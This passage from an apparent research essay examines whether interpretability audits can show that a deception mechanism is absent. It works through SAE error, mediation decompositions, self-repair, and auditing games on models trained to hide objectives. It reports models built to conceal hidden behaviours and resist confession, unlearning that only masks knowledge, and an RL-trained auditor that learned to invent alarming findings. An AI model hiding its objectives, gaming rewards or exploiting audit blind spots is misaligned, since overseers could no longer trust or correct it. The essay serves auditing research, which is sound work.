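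The same case shows how removing a feature can mislead. When a is 10 and θ is 80°, removing both features leaves a squared error of 100, because the whole activation is gone. Removing only one leaves a squared error of about 829, because nothing cancels the other feature's u part. The model then has a large activation in the u direction, where it originally had none. A team that saw the output change could credit the removed feature with a role that nothing in the original model plays.

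A search for a deception feature might succeed in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with one seed and fail in one trained with another, because a feature that one SAE learns may be part of the other's error. However, Engels and colleagues found that separately trained SAEs of different sizes reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so the difficulty probably comes from the activations rather than from a flaw in one SAE. They varied only the size, and repeating the comparison across seeds would help separate the model's contribution to the error from the SAE's.

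### How much of the error is computation

The best available estimate is that a linear map can predict 15–72% of the error in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. If most of that consists of missed features, and the same range applied to the car dealer's assistant, between 0.3 and 1.4 of the missing 2 points would run through undiscovered features. This calculation assumes that each part of the error affects the answer in proportion to its size, which Engels and colleagues showed only for average loss at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It also leaves out the nonlinear part of the error, which may include computation too.

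The circuit experiments show more directly that Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B use the error, but only for subject-verb agreement. The comparisons with random changes in GPT-2 small don't show what share of the error is computation. None of these results covers a frontier model or a behaviour like deception.

A team can get more specific evidence by measuring its own direct effect over many pairs of prompts. With an SAE on the whole residual stream, the 2 points come entirely from the difference between the two prompts' errors. Noise could produce such an effect for one pair by chance, but over many pairs it should push the answer in both directions and roughly average out. If the error kept pushing towards "no accident" whenever the prompt promised a commission, the team would have to treat it as part of the explanation and find out whether it came from a known feature that the SAE had measured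 badly or from something it had missed.

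## Do explained and unexplained shares add up?

So far, the car example has treated the 8 points that run through the features and the 2 points that bypass them as separate amounts. A fourth run of the model can test whether they are. The team takes the prompt without the commission, sets the features to the values they had with the commission, and gets a score of 5. If the two amounts were separate, the score would have been 8, because removing the features' response from the prompt with the commission lowered the score by 8.

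The missing 3 points arise only when the features and the rest of the model respond to the commission together. The total effect of 10 therefore has three parts:

- pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 5
- pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 2
- interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3

This is VanderWeele's three-way decomposition. "Pure" means that only one side responds, which is the features in the first line and everything else in the second. The indirect effect of 8 used so far is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

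The mediated share therefore depends on the direction of patching. Putting no-commission values into the run with the commission (noising) gives 80%, the share of the effect that disappears if the features don't respond. Putting commission values into the run without it (denoising) gives 50%, the share that the features produce if nothing else responds. Both are correct, but reporting only "80% explained" omits that 3 of those 8 points also depend on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that noising is the default in interpretability research.

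### How a residual of zero can mislead

Interaction can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then acts on the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins affect the disease alone, so although the drug works, its pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero.

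Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar patterns inside networks. They call it an AND gate when a component needs all of its inputs, an OR gate when any one input is enough, and an ADDER gate when each input contributes its own amount. If the features and the rest of the model in the car example were the two inputs, the scores might look like this:

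| Pattern | Only features respond | Only the rest responds | Both respond | Share by noising | Share by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Car example | 5 | 2 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| OR | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% |

The AND row could lead someone to claim wrongly that a mechanism is absent. Suppose the team has read every feature in M. Noising gives a direct effect of zero, which suggests that the unread parts aren't involved, even though the commission would have no effect without them. In the OR row, denoising attributes the whole effect to the features, even though the unread parts alone would produce the same false answer.

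A team can guard against both mistakes by measuring how much of the effect the rest of the model produces alone and how much is missing when the features act alone, then reporting the larger amount. In the car example, these amounts are 2 and 5 (10 − 5), so the unread parts have a role in up to half of the effect.

OR gates also allow a circuit to be faithful while leaving out a mechanism. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. If either of two separate paths can lead the assistant to say "no accident", a method that favors small circuits will drop one of them without reducing faithfulness.

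Chen and colleagues propose searching for circuits by both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. As the definitions predict, removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The two searches need to return circuits of similar size, or some ADDER connections will get the wrong label.

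### Dividing the direct effect again

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition also splits the pure direct effect. It needs a fixed reference level for the mediator, m\*, and for a set of features one obvious choice is to switch them off. Suppose the assistant then scores −1 with the commission and −2 without it. With the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the 10 points divide as follows:

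| Component | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m\*) − Y(a′, m\*) = −1 + 2 | 1 |
| Reference interaction | Pure direct effect − controlled direct effect = 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | The interaction from the three-way version | 3 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 5 − 0 | 5 |

The reference interaction is the part that requires the features to be on but does not require the commission to change them. The variants on chromosome 15 may work partly like this. If they harmed only smokers, without making anyone smoke more, their whole effect would count as direct, even though nobody would get cancer from them without smoking.

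In the car example, an unread part might use the commission to shade the truth only while a "reassuring tone" feature is active. The tone is the same with and without the commission, so ordinary patching would leave the tone unchanged. But switching the features off removes 90% of the commission's effect, leaving only 1 point. We now have shares of 50%, 80% and 90% for the same model.

The split depends on the reference level, which is arbitrary. If the team used the features' no-commission values as m\*, the reference interaction would be zero, leaving three parts instead of four.

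### Why the parts of a transformer interact

Interaction is hard to avoid in transformers because the residual stream bypasses every component. Later layers receive only the sum of a component's output and the signal that bypassed it. Patching the component changes one part of that sum and leaves the other as it was, and the later layers' response depends on both.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the interaction:

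|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are how far the component's output and the bypass each move when the input switches from a′ to a. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the score changes as the stream moves.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and the score is its square. The component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. The score is 25 with both changes, 4 with only the component's, 9 with only the bypass's and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. Multiplying the two changes by the curvature of the square, which is 2 everywhere, also gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Halving both changes would reduce the interaction to 3. If the score were proportional to the stream, the curvature and the interaction would both be zero.

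Interaction is therefore zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the score add. The effects add in many of the small transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that does well on those programs may still fail on a trained model.

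In trained models, the choice of prompts strongly affects how closely noising and denoising results match. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each method and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For naming who receives an object, it was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the names and 0.509 when they used entirely different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with entirely different names was 0.15.

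Using nearly identical prompts can hide a mechanism. GPT-2 small has heads that help it detect repeated names. When the second prompt used different names and repeated none of them, one of these heads ranked second of 144 by noising. If the second prompt had only swapped the names, the head would have dropped out of the top 26, because a name would still be repeated and the head would do almost the same thing on both prompts. A safety team could likewise make its shares add up neatly by choosing two prompts on which the mechanism it is looking for behaves almost identically.

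### Many small effects can make a large one

A team that can't read most of a model might still switch off the unread parts one at a time. If none of them changes the answer, it is tempting to conclude that they don't matter. But for two parts A and B,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction.

When two OR-type paths lead to the same false answer, removing one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, while removing both eliminates it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a milder case in GPT-2 small. The model reads that an event lasted from one year "to the year 17" and has to choose a later year. Replacing the output of its second MLP with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the third's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 total of the separate drops.

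With more parts, every group of two or more has its own cross-interaction term, so n parts have 2ⁿ − n − 1 terms. Three parts have 4 such terms, 26 have about 67 million, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Many of these terms may be close to zero, but scores for single heads aren't enough to identify which.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with far fewer variables. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, two mediators give eight versions of the indirect effect through the first one alone, depending on the values the other paths take. It also criticises an earlier method that reported each path's effect as a share of the sum of all the path effects, because that sum does not generally equal the total effect.

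### The GPT-2 heads that help and then hurt

The clearest evidence that a residual has no fixed size comes from the 26-head GPT-2 circuit that reproduced so few of the model's errors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompts about who receives an object. They replaced heads' outputs with those from prompts that had different names and no repetition, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell:

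| Fall in score | Other 118 heads running normally | Other 118 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit running normally | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit patched | 4.75 | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, patching all 144 heads would lower the score by 6.19. It lowered the score by only 3.68 on average, less than patching the circuit alone. The same held for 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts.

Patching the other heads lowers the score by 1.44 points while the circuit is working, so they are helping. Once the circuit is gone, patching them raises the score by 1.08 points, so they must have been pushing the output towards the wrong name. The residual is therefore +39% or −29% of the 3.68 points that all heads contribute together, depending on whether the circuit is working. The circuit's own share is 129% when the other heads are running.

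A similar problem arises when a developer retrains a model to remove a deception circuit. A residual measured before retraining describes what the other parts do while the circuit is present. After retraining, those parts might make deception less likely, as the GPT-2 heads came to make the right name less likely, or they might take over the circuit's function.

### Backups and self-repair

Some heads do take over when others are knocked out. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which mapped the 26-head circuit, found heads that mattered for copying the right name only after the heads that normally copy it had been knocked out. It suggests that these backups may have developed because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

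McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer added directly to the model's preferred answer, then removed the layer and measured how much the preference fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it and so would be expected to reduce the preference by at least that much.

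Two effects explain most of the difference. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs also normally reduce support for the preferred answer, and they did so less once that answer had lost support. In the middle layers, these effects together offset about 70% of the loss, so a layer that contributed 10 points might seem to contribute only 3.

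McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components are more likely to have this protection. They don't know why models develop it, but they speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail.

This can badly distort a ranking, as it does for the strongest name-copying head in GPT-2 small. The score rises by 2.58 points when only this head responds to the change of prompt, but falls by just 0.29 when it is the only head that doesn't respond. The interaction of −2.28 drops the head from first place to twelfth.

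Self-repair can make a mechanism look absent after the team has removed it, as well as making a feature look unnecessary. The team might find the main mechanism for deception, remove it and conclude that none is left. A backup mechanism would have looked harmless if the team had tested it before the removal. The team needs to repeat the search on the changed model, ideally with prompts that made the original model deceive.

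These reactions also occur when nobody intervenes on the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if two contributions are equal in length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

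When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. In the open model OLMo 7B, this behaviour was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as each layer adding candidate features, some of which the next layer removes. A deception feature that is active at one layer may therefore be gone at the next, and the residuals measured at the two layers may not match.

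GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Most detailed measurements of interaction come from GPT-2 small, so they may be a poor guide to how strongly the parts of newer models interact.

### Searching for groups instead of single parts

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) aims to find circuits without being misled by backups. It starts from a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to have made no difference. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything. Under that condition, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

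In a network, they patch a set of components M and pin some later components W, which they call witnesses, at the values they had in the original run:

effect with witnesses = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The pinned components can't react to the patch. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup name-copying heads an effect of 0.74 and the main ones only 0.14. Patching with witnesses gave the backup heads an effect of 0.60 and the main ones 1.16.

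A safety team could use both versions. Pinning the other components shows what a feature contributed to an answer the model gave, while leaving them free shows whether removing the feature would prevent that answer.

Researchers rarely know which components to pin or which to patch together, and there are too many possible sets to try them all. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a method that gives each attention head an adjustable score. It repeatedly draws a set of heads, favouring heads with high scores, and patches that set. If the effect is large, it raises the scores of the heads in the set. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink. For Llama 3.1 8B, they went from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.

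The researchers tested this on three models and five tasks. "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch the circuit, relative to patching every head. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Each figure is an average over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
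| JuntaLearner, one setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, a fast approximation of separate patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The gain over patching each head separately is small unless the researchers tune the settings for each task, and they chose those settings using the same scores the table reports. Pinning witnesses, the idea behind the method, also helped less than the GPT-2 example suggests. It lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3-1.7B it improved the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets improved every score on every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

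JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on larger models. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, while patching the heads one by one took 97 minutes. It was slower than patching on the two smaller models. The experiments mainly covered attention heads, and every task had a known right answer. The method could help a team look for backups to a deception mechanism the team has already found, but it needs an example of the behaviour to start.

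### Interaction as a diagnostic

A measure that removes interaction can miss heads whose effects depend on other heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by pure indirect effect, only one of the nine heads that track repeated names and positions made the top 26, though all nine did when ranked by noising. These heads contribute almost nothing unless later heads use their output.

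They recommend reporting the interaction instead, citing a precedent from medicine. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it can carry important clinical and biological information. In a network, a large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, while a small one indicates that noising and denoising give similar results for that component. Negative values often indicate that parts do overlapping work, and positive values that parts depend on each other.

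However, the sign of an interaction is only a hint. Four of GPT-2's supposed backup heads behave like the main name-copying heads and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were running. Another head had an interaction close to zero, yet it went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24 when the main heads were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that measuring interaction is "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search". Researchers knew where to look because an earlier team had knocked out groups of heads by hand.

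That search quickly becomes impractical. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching every pair takes about 524,000 runs per prompt, and patching every group of three takes about 178 million. Patching every possible set would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

To support a claim that a mechanism is absent, the team can start with a much smaller test, which measures the interaction between the features it has read and everything else. This takes four runs for each pair of prompts, only one more than the team already needs for the direct effect. It also tests the earlier sensitivity calculation's assumption that the two parts add up. If the interaction is large, the team can't treat the unread parts as a fixed remainder.

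A small interaction is less conclusive, because opposite interactions can cancel. One unread part might add 3 points when combined with the features while another removes 3. The team can check for this by dividing the unread parts into groups, for example by layer, and measuring each group's interaction with the features separately. The number of runs then grows with the number of groups instead of doubling with each new component. The team would still miss interactions that cancel within a group.

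## Can planted mechanisms show what a search would miss?

A team that has found no deception mechanism needs to know how often its search would have found one if one existed. How much of the model the team has explained does not measure this.

The team can measure how often the search behind its absence claim misses something. It trains a known hidden behaviour into copies of the model, runs the same search on each copy, and counts the misses. Laboratories calibrate instruments in a similar way, by testing them on samples whose contents they already know.

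Suppose the team makes 20 copies of the car dealer's assistant, each trained to mislead buyers under a different condition. Colleagues who don't know the conditions search all 20 and find 14 of the mechanisms, a detection rate of 70%. Suppose also that, before searching the real assistant, the team thought there was a 10% chance that it contained such a mechanism. Out of 1,000 models like it, 100 would have the mechanism and the search would miss 30 of those. If the search never raises a false alarm, the 900 clean models also give null results, so the chance that a model with a null result has the mechanism is

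30 / (30 + 900) = 3.2%.

This is Bayes' rule. With a prior probability p, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the general form is

P(mechanism, given a null result) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The formula includes the false-alarm rate but not the explained share. False alarms make little difference to a null result. If the search wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, the 3.2% would rise only to 4%. False alarms matter more when the search finds something, because at that rate 180 of the 250 alarms would be false. Auditors who got used to dismissing alarms might dismiss real ones too, which would raise the miss rate.

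Twenty copies are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 runs from about 46% to 88%, which would leave a chance of 1.3% to 5.7%.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers call tests like this auditing games. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of the teams found it. That is a detection rate of 75%, but with four teams the confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result does not show how detection varies between mechanisms.

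The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, whose scores guide another model's training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

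Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors. Some of the agents could use NLAs, which translate activations into text. To win, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

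That is a large improvement in the search, but one audit that finds nothing would still be weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. It would lower a 10% prior probability that the mechanism is present to only about 8.6–8.9%.

Repeating the audit helps if the runs succeed or fail independently. At a 12–15% success rate per run, 20 such runs would have a 92–96% chance of finding this objective at least once. But those figures apply only to this objective, and another model might contain a mechanism that every run would miss.

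The successful NLAs read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A team auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide its choice of layer, so its miss rate could be higher than this game suggests.

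### A benchmark where interpretability helped little

*AuditBench* covers more mechanisms. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

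With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many varied texts and showed the agent how the target continued them. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty, by adding a direction to its activations, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

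SAEs did help in one case. The agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, 8 of 16 with SAEs, and 15 of 16 with the best tools that used only the model's text.

The agent sometimes missed a behaviour even when the SAE gave it a good clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A detection rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including whoever reads the output. Better features would not fix this kind of miss, and a higher explained share would not reveal it.

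Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. The chat-only agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Such differences limit how much repeating a search can help. If a search always finds half of all mechanisms and never finds the rest, repeating it will not raise its detection rate above 50%.

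These rates also overstate how well a real audit would do, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could succeed with any one of ten guesses. A team auditing a real model has to decide whether the model is clean, and may discard the correct guess along with nine wrong ones.

### Audits that read neurons

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the design of the neuron study by Shone and Dunlap. Of the study's 68 fine-tuned models, 58 had hidden behaviours and 10 had nothing planted. Claude Opus 5.5 audited them without knowing what each had been trained to do. It examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

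It was right in 40% of the audits when it could read only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it could read neurons as well.

One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. This is encouraging for auditing the car dealer's assistant, whose lie depends on a remark about a mechanic that the test conversations might never include.

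With a 10% prior and no false alarms, the results imply the following:

| Study and tools | Planted behaviour found | Chance left after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs without training data | 12–15% | 8.6–8.9% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Shone and Dunlap, outputs only | 40% | 6.3% |
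| Shone and Dunlap, with neurons | 75% | 2.7% |

The rows do not rank the tools, because the studies used different models, auditors and definitions of success.

Even if an auditor found all 58 hidden behaviours, the miss rate could be as high as 5% by the 3/n rule. That limit applies only to mechanisms like the 58. Auditing each model three times doesn't triple the sample, since a mechanism that is hard to find once will probably be hard to find again.

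### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

Shone and Dunlap also studied a case where researchers knew what a model had contained. Developers use "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and often check the result with a multiple-choice test. The study covered 23 models that had been through unlearning meant to remove cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

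The researchers then looked at the probability each model assigned to the text of every answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter. As 新智元 reports, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The study concludes from this that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge. In some models, text about the subject seemed to disrupt the computation. In others, the answer formed in earlier layers and the model suppressed it near the end.

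A developer who relied on the multiple-choice scores could have wrongly claimed that the knowledge was absent. The results from the other nine models do not prove that unlearning works, because a different test might recover knowledge that this one missed.

The models in this test had learned the facts in ordinary training, so nothing had to be planted. Their earlier answers were the evidence that the facts were there. Other developers who claim to have removed something from a model could likewise first check that their search finds it in the original.

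### Controls for false alarms and chance

Testing a search on clean models shows how often it raises false alarms. Ten models give only a rough estimate, since a search that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

Planted mechanisms can also help improve auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor on models with behaviours planted in their instructions. When they rewarded it for each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, but still had to include models without planted behaviours to keep false positives low.

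A network with random weights is a more extreme control, because it has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes and circuit discovery can also produce plausible-looking explanations of such networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested SAEs on Pythia models over a wide range of sizes. In many settings, the SAEs scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones, both on reconstruction and on automated ratings of how interpretable their features were.

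The features may just reflect differences between words, as with the probe on an untrained network described earlier. The features a team finds in a trained model might also describe the prompt instead of the model's computation. The team could then explain a large share of the activations and still have little chance of recognising deception.

The team can't measure a miss rate on random networks, because they contain no mechanism to miss. Random networks are also a poor substitute for the clean models the team needs to measure false alarms. Those should be working models that resemble the one it is auditing, such as copies fine-tuned on harmless conversations.

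A search can also miss a mechanism because of the examples it happened to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from an original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole circuit-finding procedure on each. They also varied the procedure's settings and the wording of the prompts.

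To compare two circuits, researchers divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. Small changes to the data or the settings produced very different circuits, partly because a connection's effect varies widely from prompt to prompt, even when calculated exactly. The fast approximations that most circuit-finding methods use add more noise.

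Suppose a connection that the assistant needs for deception enters the circuit in 60% of these repetitions. A team that finds and inspects only one circuit then has a 40% chance of missing the connection. It could reduce that risk by inspecting every connection that appears in any of the 100 circuits. The certified circuits described earlier instead keep only what appears consistently. Resampling can measure this source of misses without a planted behaviour, but it cannot reveal a mechanism that none of the original prompts trigger.

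### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

The main objection to calibration is that a mechanism deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. If so, a search that finds 75% of planted behaviours might find a much smaller share of unplanted ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were narrowly fine-tuned on explicit behaviours. They cite research by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A concerning behaviour that develops gradually, across many kinds of training data, might be represented more diffusely.

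Auditors can also benefit from information that would not exist in a real case. In earlier work on the hidden-objective model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. If a mechanism had developed during the original training, it would be in both versions, and the comparison might not reveal it.

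How researchers plant a behaviour greatly affects how often a search finds it, even when the behaviour is the same. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. A null result would lower a 10% prior to 5.1% at the first rate but only to 8.0% at the second. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with an unintended mechanism.

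Some methods carry over from one kind of planted behaviour to another. Rosu and Wang's auditor was trained on behaviours written into instructions, and its skill transferred to *AuditBench* models, where the behaviours are in the weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, however, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models with a type of probe that had detected such behaviour in earlier research. Pushing activations along the probe's direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an auditor would not normally know the trigger. Switching off a behaviour is a different task from detecting it, so this result is only indirect evidence about miss rates.

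None of this tests the objection directly, because a direct test would need naturally occurring mechanisms that researchers already knew were present. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of tools in auditing games transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

Searches have sometimes helped explain mechanisms that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. However, the investigators already had the strange answers to start from. Nor can we calculate a success rate from such cases, because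 nobody can count the mechanisms that the searches missed.

Planted mechanisms could also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, while a deceptive habit that arose by accident might be revealed as soon as an auditor asked about it. A model capable of hiding its intentions could still be harder to audit than either kind of model.

If the objection is right, the miss rate for planted mechanisms is a lower limit on the miss rate for natural ones. Calibration is therefore better at discrediting an absence claim than at supporting one. A search that misses 42% of planted mechanisms, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, would miss at least that share of natural ones, and a developer should not rely on it alone. A search that misses 5% of planted mechanisms has passed a necessary test, but it could still miss a much larger share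 of natural ones.

The team can treat the difference as another assumption in a sensitivity analysis. If the search found natural mechanisms half as often as planted ones, the 75% detection rate with neurons would fall to 37.5%, and the chance that the mechanism exists despite a null result would rise from 2.7% to 6.5%. To choose the discount less arbitrarily, the team could plant the same behaviour in several ways and use the lowest detection rate. It could also test the search on things the model learned in ordinary training, such as refusing certain requests, without telling the auditors what to look for. Those tests would still be biased towards behaviours that someone has already noticed, which are probably easier to find than unnoticed ones.
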